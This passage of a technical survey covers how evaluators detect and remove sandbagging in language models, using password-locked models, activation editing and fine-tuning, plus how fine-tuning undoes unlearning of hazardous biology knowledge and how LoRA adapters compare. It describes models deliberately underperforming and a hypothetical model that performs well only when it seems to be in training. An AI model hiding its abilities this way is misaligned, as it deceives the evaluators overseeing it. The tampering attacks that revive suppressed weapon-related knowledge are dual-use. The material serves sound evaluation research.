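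The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations, without being allowed to train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune them. Its judgement of a model counted as correct only if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a benign model.

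| Model | What it did | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on computer-security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

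Without training, the blue team got only one of the five models right, Oak. It suspected every benign model and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. With training, it got two right, Cedar and Maple, but changed its mind about Oak.

The transcripts misled the team because Cedar made the mistakes a weaker model would naturally make. Yew was a weaker model, but its padding made the team expect more of it, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate. Prompting was no more helpful. The team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, some unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. Many raised the benign models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', and different models responded to different prompts.

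In an earlier, easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign model. The benign models in that game had no strange habits. The red team made the sandbaggers by training them on the output of a model it had told to underperform, which left some obviously intentional errors for the blue team to find.

### Why removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it

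Once the blue team could train the models, it chose one test question that a model had struggled with and fine-tuned the model on a correct answer from Claude, a more capable model. After this training, Cedar did better than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to try the same on Oak's security exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

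Oak's password added only 13 points on that test, while the training added 35, so the share recovered was about 2.7. The training clearly did more than undo the lock. It may have taught Oak to use the tools, or corrected another weakness that the password left in place. The 35-point gain is therefore a large overestimate of Oak's hidden capability.

Benign models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to think it was sandbagging. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. The team also kept the training checkpoint with the best test score, which would tend to inflate an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

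Suppose a model scores 40% before this sort of training and 50% afterwards. It may have been sandbagging, or it may not have known what kind of answer the test required. An evaluator measuring the model's capability can report 50% in either case, but the improvement alone doesn't show whether the model was hiding something. This is why Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that, in the short term, developers train models on the evaluation task even without evidence of sandbagging.

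Detecting sandbagging is still useful. A developer that finds real sandbagging has learned something alarming about its model, and would have reason to doubt other tests on which it hadn't trained the model. It can't learn this from a training routine that raises every model's score, whether or not the model is sandbagging.

### Why training on other tasks failed

The blue team had no demonstrations ready for the security exercises, so it trained Oak on reasoning and coding questions and checked whether it improved on the security exercises. It did not, so the team lowered its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, even though Oak was sandbagging.

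Training Cedar on one demonstration of a science question raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points. Cedar sandbagged in both subjects, so the demonstration corrected the behaviour that was also lowering its security score. Oak sandbagged only in security, so training it on other tasks didn't change its behaviour there. Greenblatt and colleagues got the same result when they trained their models on subjects in which the models weren't hiding capabilities.

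The trusted reference model, which both teams knew to be honest, also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on. Training it on a coding example raised its score on some reasoning questions by ten points. Improvement on other tasks, or the lack of it, therefore didn't prove whether a model was sandbagging.

The blue team also trained the models not to refuse harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no sandbagger's score improved, and most scores got worse. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, though Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. The result supports Redwood Research's concern that a helpful-only model may still sandbag.

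These findings come from ten models, counting those in the trial game, and a single blue team, so the scores of one and two out of five are weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general. The reasons for the mistakes are more informative. Some mistakes came from the red team's tricks, such as Cedar's imitation of a weaker model, and others came from the time limit, which kept the blue team from training Yew at all and from training Oak on the security exercises.

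### Editing the model's activations

Evaluators with white-box access can also read or change a model's activations. The blue team had some success with *probes*, simple classifiers that it trained to recognise deception in the activations. The probes pointed to Cedar, but the added habit of using double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. In 2026, several researchers tried to remove the sandbagging by changing the activations.

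*The Elicitation Game* found that fine-tuning could elicit hidden abilities but that *activation steering*, which usually means adding a fixed set of values to the activations, could not. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) argue that the steering failed because it didn't set the activations to the right value.

They record a model's activations on about 40 questions, once when it is answering honestly and once when it is sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*, scaled to a length of 1. For any set of activations *h*, the product *h*·*v* shows how far along this direction the model is. *Reference-grafting* replaces that value with *t*, the average value when the model is honest, and leaves everything else alone:

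h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

In one small model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. When Le and colleagues gradually raised it from −28 to +68, accuracy barely changed until roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, a common form of steering, covers only about 29% of the distance and recovered just 26% of the hidden ability.

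In tests on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using simple science questions, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap. It matched fine-tuning on every model without changing any weights. On locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It worked on three models built for coding, but results on a general-purpose model were fragile.

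These figures don't compare grafting and fine-tuning on equal terms. Grafting needs examples of the model answering honestly, which in the main experiments came from using the password. Fine-tuning needs good demonstrations but no password. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model may have neither the password nor good demonstrations, but can at least try to write a demonstration.

Le and colleagues offer a partial answer to this problem. A direction they found using school science questions also elicited hazardous knowledge, so an evaluator might be able to collect honest answers to harmless questions and use them to find a direction that works on other topics. However, the direction depends on how the model came to sandbag. One found in a model instructed to underperform didn't work on a model that had learned to underperform in training.

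The location of the edit also matters. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, propose that a model's early layers encode the intention to sandbag and that a later layer uses this to determine the answer. An edit before the last of the early layers gets overwritten, and an edit after the answer is determined comes too late, but changing a single layer between those points should be enough. This worked in 28 of 33 runs on three models, with a median recovery of 96%.

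Grafting failed on *circuit-broken* models, which are further trained to scramble their activations whenever the password is absent. The scrambling happens at many layers, so later layers undo any single correction. Tan and colleagues overcame this by storing what the model computes when it reads the password and inserting it into later runs. This shows that the models still had the ability, but the method isn't much use to an evaluator without the password.

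### A test in which fine-tuning did badly

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity of attention heads when a model answers honestly and when it sandbags. Attention heads are the components of a model that move information between different parts of a text. The paper measures which heads tend to be active together and finds that groups of heads that normally work together become less closely connected during sandbagging.

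Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored some of the hidden ability and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. The researchers then trained a few new parameters for those heads on correct demonstrations, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They compared this with SFT of all the weights and SFT through a LoRA adapter, using the same number of demonstrations for each method.

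The table shows the average accuracy over five runs. The first four models were instructed to sandbag on MMLU. The other four were versions of Mistral with locks trained into them.

| Model | LoRA adapter | All weights | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 64.9% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.1% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.5% | Not reported | 76.8% |
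| Password-locked, base | 39.2% | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 21.5% | 17.8% | 51.6% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 55.2% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 34.0% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

All three methods did well on the models that were following an instruction, such as Mistral-24B, which had scored about 24% before any training. The LoRA adapter usually scored a few points below full fine-tuning, but results varied so much between runs that most of these differences mean little. On Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation was 11 points for LoRA, 19 for full fine-tuning and only about one for the attention-head method. The attention-head method's consistency may matter more to an evaluator than the higher average.

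The results for the password-locked models are harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning reliably unlocked such models. Here, neither form of fine-tuning recovered much, though LoRA did better than training all the weights. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 57.8% on the base model and 51.4% on the instruct model, about as good as the attention-head method or better.

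The most likely explanation is the number of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues studied what a few demonstrations could achieve, using four and sixteen in one comparison. Their tests were all multiple-choice, a format for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning can still elicit the hidden capabilities, but an evaluator who sees no improvement after training on a handful of multiple-choice answers has learned very little about whether the model has them. Worked examples in the prompt are also worth trying, since they take almost no effort.

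### Whether planted locks are too easy to open

The main objection to all of this work is that the locks are artificial. Researchers add them with a small amount of training, so it may not be surprising that a small amount of training removes them. A model that underperformed strategically, without researchers training it to, might be much harder to change.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection. They trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Some learned the task first and acquired the lock later, as in the main experiments. Others had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the total was still small. This suggests that locks added later are easier to remove, though not by an enormous factor. However, results from a toy task may not carry over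 to frontier models.

They also acknowledge other differences that the experiment doesn't address. Their locked models had been trained specifically to do the task well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than it would be in an ordinary model. The weak policy had learned from the strong one, so even its poor answers gave RL a useful training signal. And a password is a very simple condition, while whether a real model holds back could depend on its circumstances in much more complicated ways.

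Taylor and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a model aware of its situation could perform well whenever it seemed to be in training, for instance on questions with easily checked answers, and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Fine-tuning would then appear to have worked. None of the locked models could do this, because they followed a fixed rule rather than pursuing a goal.

The planted locks may, however, be harder to detect than real sandbagging. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model directly, so it never had to work out when or how to underperform. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to reason about it first, and an evaluator could read that reasoning. Jang and colleagues found their own models easy to catch for this reason, though even a monitor that saw only the final answers could identify them.

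Le and colleagues tried to avoid passwords by using RL to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the wording so that the model couldn't rely on any particular phrase. Grafting recovered about 99% of the gap. This is some evidence that grafting doesn't depend on a password, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and its training had still rewarded it for sandbagging.

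Planted locks are therefore more useful for exposing weak elicitation methods than for confirming strong ones. If a method can't open a lock that researchers made in a few hours, evaluators have little reason to trust it against a model that is resisting. Cross-task training failed on Oak, and RL failed on several of the Qwen models. SFT on good demonstrations of the task itself has the best record so far, but that record comes only from models that weren't trying to defeat it. Taylor and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, in which researchers train a model on invented documents that give it reasons to sandbag and leave it to work out when to do so.

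## Experiments comparing adversarial prompting with fine-tuning

In the password experiments, researchers hid abilities so that they could test ways of finding them. Developers may suppress knowledge for a different reason, to keep a model from helping anyone make a weapon. One method is *unlearning*, further training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model and leave its other abilities intact. If unlearning only hides the knowledge, an evaluator can try to recover it by searching for prompts that bring it back or by changing the model itself. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on the same models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

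### Eleven attacks on suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods on the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method, at evenly spaced points in training, and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They tested each model on WMDP-Bio, the four-option biology test from the experiments on resisting RL. Guessing scores 25% on this test.

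Five of the eleven attacks were *input attacks*, which change only the model's input text. Software generated the text in four of them, using the model's gradients, its estimates of how likely a piece of text is, or suggestions from another language model. People wrote the fifth by hand. The other six were *tampering attacks*, which change the model's activations or weights. Two altered the activations, and one pruned the model by deleting the weights that seemed to matter least. The last three used fine-tuning. One trained all the weights on biology text, another trained a LoRA adapter on biology text, and the third trained a LoRA adapter on unrelated text. Every attack had to work on any question in the test, so that it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

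A model may also do badly on WMDP-Bio because unlearning has damaged it in general. The researchers therefore gave each model an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio score − score from guessing)

A perfect method scores 1. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so its unlearning score was (44 − 1) / (70 − 25), or 0.96, the best of the eight methods. The table shows the best version of four of the methods.

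| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

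An evaluator who used only the five input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the model's knowledge of the subject. Tampering restored nearly all of it. Tamper attack resistance was the only method that withstood tampering, but it impaired the model's ability to write fluent sentences.

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 training steps, although their appendix lists some attacks that ran for 25 or 50 steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. One step is far too little to teach a model a field of biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

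### How well one attack predicts another

For each model, Che and colleagues recorded how many points each of the eleven attacks added, then looked for groups of attacks whose results rose and fell together. Three numbers per model accounted for 89% of the variation, whereas eleven would be needed if the attacks had nothing in common. The researchers therefore describe resistance to the attacks as lying in a low-dimensional space. Attacks that look quite different may exploit related weaknesses.

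The 89% figure probably makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because the input attacks were similar to one another (with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97) and nearly all of the 65 models came from eight training runs. The clearest division was between fine-tuning on biology text and everything else. Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text behaved more like the simpler input attacks.

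This overlap is useful because nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineers, who test a structure under a heavier load than it will have to carry. If fine-tuning is a stronger attack than prompting, a model that withstands fine-tuning should also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

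On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text matched or beat the best input attack. As a harder test, authors affiliated with the AI Security Institute ran a private input attack without telling the rest of the team how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

These estimates are cautious, but they can be far too high. For representation rerouting, the score after tampering was 38 points above the highest score from input attacks. A developer that has kept the model as it was before unlearning can get a similar estimate by testing that version, which scored 70% here. Fine-tuning is more useful to an outside evaluator who has only the suppressed model.

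Che and colleagues also tried to predict how successful the strongest input attack would be. They fitted a linear model to results from a few known attacks and tested it on held-out unlearning methods and input attacks. With four known attacks, all on inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, about 59% and 69%. Including tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks.

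They argue that this understates the value of tampering, because the input attacks they left out resembled the ones they kept, and a new kind of attack might not. That is plausible, but tampering predicted the institute's private attack less well than the others. Only pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text still correlated clearly with that attack's success. Tampering results on WMDP-Bio also added little to ordinary WMDP-Bio scores as predictors of results on the institute's own biology evaluation.

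The researchers repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning got more compliance than the best of the five input attacks on every model except the one trained to comply, which had few refusals left to remove. With only nine models, they found no reliable correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack. They also tried Cascade, Haize Labs' private multi-turn attack. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success but generally didn't exceed it, so fine-tuning is not a safe upper estimate for every kind of prompting.

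### Spending a limited budget

These results favour fine-tuning early if the evaluator can train the model. By the paper's count, the gradient-guided searches took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes, while most of the fine-tuning runs took 16 or fewer forward and backward passes. The passes aren't equally long, so these counts are only a rough guide to compute, but the difference is large.

Using different kinds of attack also helps. The input attacks gave such similar results that running a fourth after the first three would add little. When Che and colleagues looked for the combinations of three attacks that best predicted the worst case, each of the top five included at least one tampering attack.

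Suppose an evaluator considers a model dangerous if it scores above 50% on some test. If it scores 35% after fine-tuning, prompts alone probably won't get it past 50%, and the evaluator can spend the remaining money on other risks. If it scores 66%, the next step depends on who can change the model. If the weights are public, the evaluator has already shown what an attacker could do. If users can only prompt the model, they may not be able to draw out the knowledge it has, and the evaluator should spend the money on a red team.

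The evaluator also has to check that fine-tuning hasn't damaged the model. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran up to 40 variants of each tampering attack on 21 open models. When they chose the variant that produced the most compliance with harmful requests, regardless of side effects, one model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged would agree to almost any request but give little useful help, so its score on a dangerous task would be too low to serve as a cautious estimate of the original model's capabilities.

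### Whether the prediction holds for frontier models

Che and colleagues tested only models derived from one 8-billion-parameter model, and they acknowledge that other models may behave differently. None of the later studies repeats their comparison on frontier systems, though several are relevant to parts of it.

Fine-tuning seems to work on larger models. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective tampering attack for each of their 21 models, which had up to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary runs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 for compliance after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. However, they studied refusals rather than suppressed knowledge, and didn't examine whether tampering predicts the success of prompts.

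Unlearning may also get weaker with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used one unlearning method to suppress medical knowledge. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of their original training, to recover the knowledge. If that trend continues, fine-tuning should remain a severe test of unlearning in much bigger models.

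It is less clear whether fine-tuning will stay ahead of prompting. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models generally lose less accuracy when a prompt bypasses their safeguards. Frontier evaluations also include long tasks that depend on tools, whereas each WMDP-Bio question needs only a single answer. A better scaffold can raise scores sharply without any training, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, so a fine-tuned model with a poor scaffold could easily do worse than the original model with a good one.

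For a frontier model, 64 out of 65 is a reason to try fine-tuning early, but it doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that no prompt will do better. An evaluator who can both fine-tune and prompt should prompt the fine-tuned model, using the best tools available, and treat the result as the cautious estimate.

### Knowledge that a model never learned

Fine-tuning quickly reversed unlearning because the knowledge was still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep it out from the start. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In the stricter version, software discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Another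 version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back into the final phase. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also improved the WMDP-Bio test after finding that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options together. Choosing the longest answer can't fully explain the earlier scores of 57% to 71% after tampering. But the best input attacks reached only 39% on the main unlearned models, and some of those gains may not have come from knowledge of biology.

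The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, over ten times as much as safeguards that other researchers had added after training could withstand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe this as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance. At three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is more than 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, counting repeated text.

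Training on that much text seems to teach the models rather than elicit what they already know, and another experiment supports this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general text unrelated to biological threats. Models with circuit breaking quickly regained their suppressed knowledge, which the text couldn't have taught them, while the filtered models didn't improve. Evaluators could run a similar check, because if a little training on unrelated text revives an ability, the model almost certainly had it already.

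The amount of training needed is a less reliable sign. Rathi and Radford measured how much training it took for a model to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as an unlearned model, though one trained with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The unlearned model improved sharply at the start, while the filtered ones improved gradually, so the shape of the training curve may be more informative than the number of tokens needed.

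Training can also make a model slower to learn a subject than it would be if it simply lacked knowledge of it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting it. At 1 billion parameters, that model needed over 20 times as many tokens as a model with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one. An evaluator who sees slow progress therefore can't assume that the model merely lacks knowledge of the subject.

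Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. By the standard of the French dictionary example, this doesn't show that the models possessed the knowledge, but the distinction might not matter to a user who can find such passages with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied passages defeated every safeguard the researchers tried.

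Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model. Their own experiments used protein models, which predict the properties of proteins rather than write text. The cost rose with model size, to about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

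The data may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. They leave open how much effort an effective dataset would take.

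## Training experiments with LoRA adapters

Che and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model in two of their fine-tuning attacks. Evaluators often do the same because training an adapter takes far fewer resources. But if an adapter also limits how much training can improve a model, an evaluator could wrongly attribute that limit to the model itself.

### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns turns a list of *k* numbers into a list of *d* numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, and training changes only those two:

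W′ = W + (α/r)BA

*B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, so their product *BA* is the same size as *W*. *A* condenses the input to *r* numbers, and *B* expands those into a change to the output. The *rank*, *r*, therefore limits how complicated the change can be. At rank 1, the adapter can only add one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by one weighted sum of the inputs.

For a matrix with *d* = *k* = 8,192, full fine-tuning trains 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers. An adapter of rank 16 trains 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144, or 0.39% as many, and doubling the rank doubles that count.

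The scale α controls how strongly the adapter affects the output. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why most implementations divide α by the rank *r*. The product *BA* is a sum of *r* rank-1 matrices, and on average the first training step changes each of them by the same amount. Dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average, so the size of the first change doesn't depend on the rank. In the lab's experiments, adapters of different ranks learned so similarly at first that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

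Training usually starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. Their product is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Changes to *A* have no effect until *B* is no longer zero, so the adapter learns slowly at first and speeds up as *B* grows. If both matrices started at zero, neither would get a training signal.

### Memory, computing and hosting

For each number it trains, a standard optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages of past gradients. At four bytes each, these take about 805 MB for full fine-tuning of the example matrix and about 3 MB for the rank-16 adapter. Both methods also keep the matrix itself in memory, which takes another 134 MB at two bytes per weight. LoRA therefore saves most of the memory used for gradients and running averages, but training still has to store activations.

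These savings often determine whether an evaluator can train a model. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) cites an estimate that full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model can require over 100 GB of GPU memory. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), researchers with a single 48 GB GPU couldn't fine-tune all of their model's weights, but could run RL with adapters of up to rank 256.

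LoRA saves less computation than memory. Full fine-tuning performs three operations of about the same size on each matrix: it runs the input through the matrix, passes the error signal back to earlier layers, and calculates how to change the matrix. LoRA greatly reduces the computation for only the last one. For a square matrix of width *N* and an adapter of rank *r*, Thinking Machines Lab counts 3*N*² multiplications for full fine-tuning and 2*N*² + 6*Nr* for LoRA. When *r* is much smaller than *N*, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications. RL also requires the model to generate many attempts, and LoRA doesn't reduce the computation for those.

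Training a LoRA adapter takes only slightly more processors than running the model, whereas full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many. An evaluator who can run an open model can therefore probably train an adapter for it. However, few outside evaluators have the hardware to run the largest models.

Hosting many adapters also takes little extra memory, because they can share one copy of the base model. An adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 0.70 billion parameters at rank 256 and about 44 million at rank 16. The rank-16 adapter takes up 88 MB at two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 GB for the model. Twenty such adapters would add less than 2 GB, while twenty fully fine-tuned copies of the model would take up 320 GB. A server can keep all the adapters in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch.

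Several adapters can share one copy of the original model, so an evaluator could test adapters trained on one, ten and a hundred demonstrations alongside the original model, with the same tools and on the same day. Merging an adapter into the model's weights removes the small amount of extra computation needed to run it, but each merged version then needs its own copy of the model.

### Whether low rank costs performance

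The first large comparison was fairly unfavourable to LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics in two ways. They trained some versions on questions with worked answers, as in ordinary SFT, and continued the original training of others on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. They applied adapters of ranks 16, 64 and 256 to all the main matrices and, for every method, searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

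The table shows the best scores for the largest adapter and for full fine-tuning. The coding scores are from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the mathematics scores are from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training data | Amount | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions and answers | 73 million tokens, repeated up to 16 times | 49.8% | 49.7% |
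| Mathematics questions and answers | 103 million tokens, repeated up to 16 times | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Raw code | Up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | Up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |

When trained on questions and answers, the largest adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning, but smaller ones could fall well short. After four passes through the coding data, the rank-16 adapter scored 35.8% and the rank-64 adapter scored 41.7%. Rank 64 did much better on mathematics, scoring 62.4%, perhaps because the original training data contained more text resembling English word problems. When trained on raw text, no adapter matched full fine-tuning. The rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match the result of full fine-tuning on 4 billion.

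Thinking Machines Lab, which sells fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, later reported that LoRA could match full fine-tuning under two main conditions. The adapter has to cover all the layers and have enough capacity for the data. The lab tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuned the learning rate for each. On small and medium-sized SFT datasets, high-rank adapters learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters also did so until they fell behind, after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

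The first condition matters because many early users followed the original LoRA paper and adapted only the attention matrices. Most of a model's weights are elsewhere, in the MLP layers. In the lab's tests, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 0.24 billion, so the problem wasn't a shortage of trainable parameters.

A rough calculation illustrates the second condition. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes about one bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could then hold around 1.4 billion bits, far fewer than the 20 billion bits in Biderman and colleagues' raw code. Two dozen demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each contain only about 48,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter on the same model, with about 3 million parameters, has more than enough capacity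 for them.

The calculation is less useful for cases in between. By this measure, a rank-16 adapter should have had just enough capacity for the coding questions and answers, but it did much worse than full fine-tuning. The two-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data, and Thinking Machines Lab says it can't yet predict exactly when LoRA will match full fine-tuning. The lab also measured how well its SFT models predicted text rather than how many problems they solved, so a small difference in its results could mean a larger one on a test like HumanEval.

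The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when there is a lot to learn, and that a higher rank delays this. Biderman and colleagues' results for small ranks are still a good reason not to rely on rank 16 when the training set is large.

### Reinforcement learning with very few parameters

RL should need much less capacity than SFT, because a demonstration can give the model thousands of tokens to imitate, while an attempt in RL may earn only a single score. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on these problems.

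*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, takes directions from the model's own weight matrices and trains only a short list of numbers that determines how to combine them. Many layers can share the same list. With 13 trained numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

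Some of that improvement may have little to do with mathematical ability. The paper also cites an earlier GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, so the 76% may partly reflect the prompt or how the software read the answers. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Across six tests, including competition problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%.

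Thirteen 16-bit numbers can't hold enough information to teach a model mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. This is close to what evaluators mean by elicitation, and it adds usefully to the single-demonstration results on password-locked models. If a tiny adapter improves a model a lot, the model very probably had most of the ability already.

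The method was less effective on Llama models, which needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, which is encouraging for work on frontier models. But all the experiments were in mathematics, and nobody has shown that training 13 numbers would bring out skill at other kinds of work, such as a long computer-security task.

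Other researchers have found that rank 1 is too low. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a larger one. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 40.5% both before training and after training with a rank-1 adapter. The score rose to 43.9% with rank 16, 42.5% with rank 32 and 44.9% with full fine-tuning.

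The learning rate may explain much of this disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for both and tried only lower alternatives for LoRA, while Morris and colleagues tuned the rate for each adapter size. The starting models also differed, and a model already trained extensively in reasoning may have less left to elicit. A difference of two or three points is also small, and rank 32 did worse than rank 16, which suggests the results are fairly noisy.

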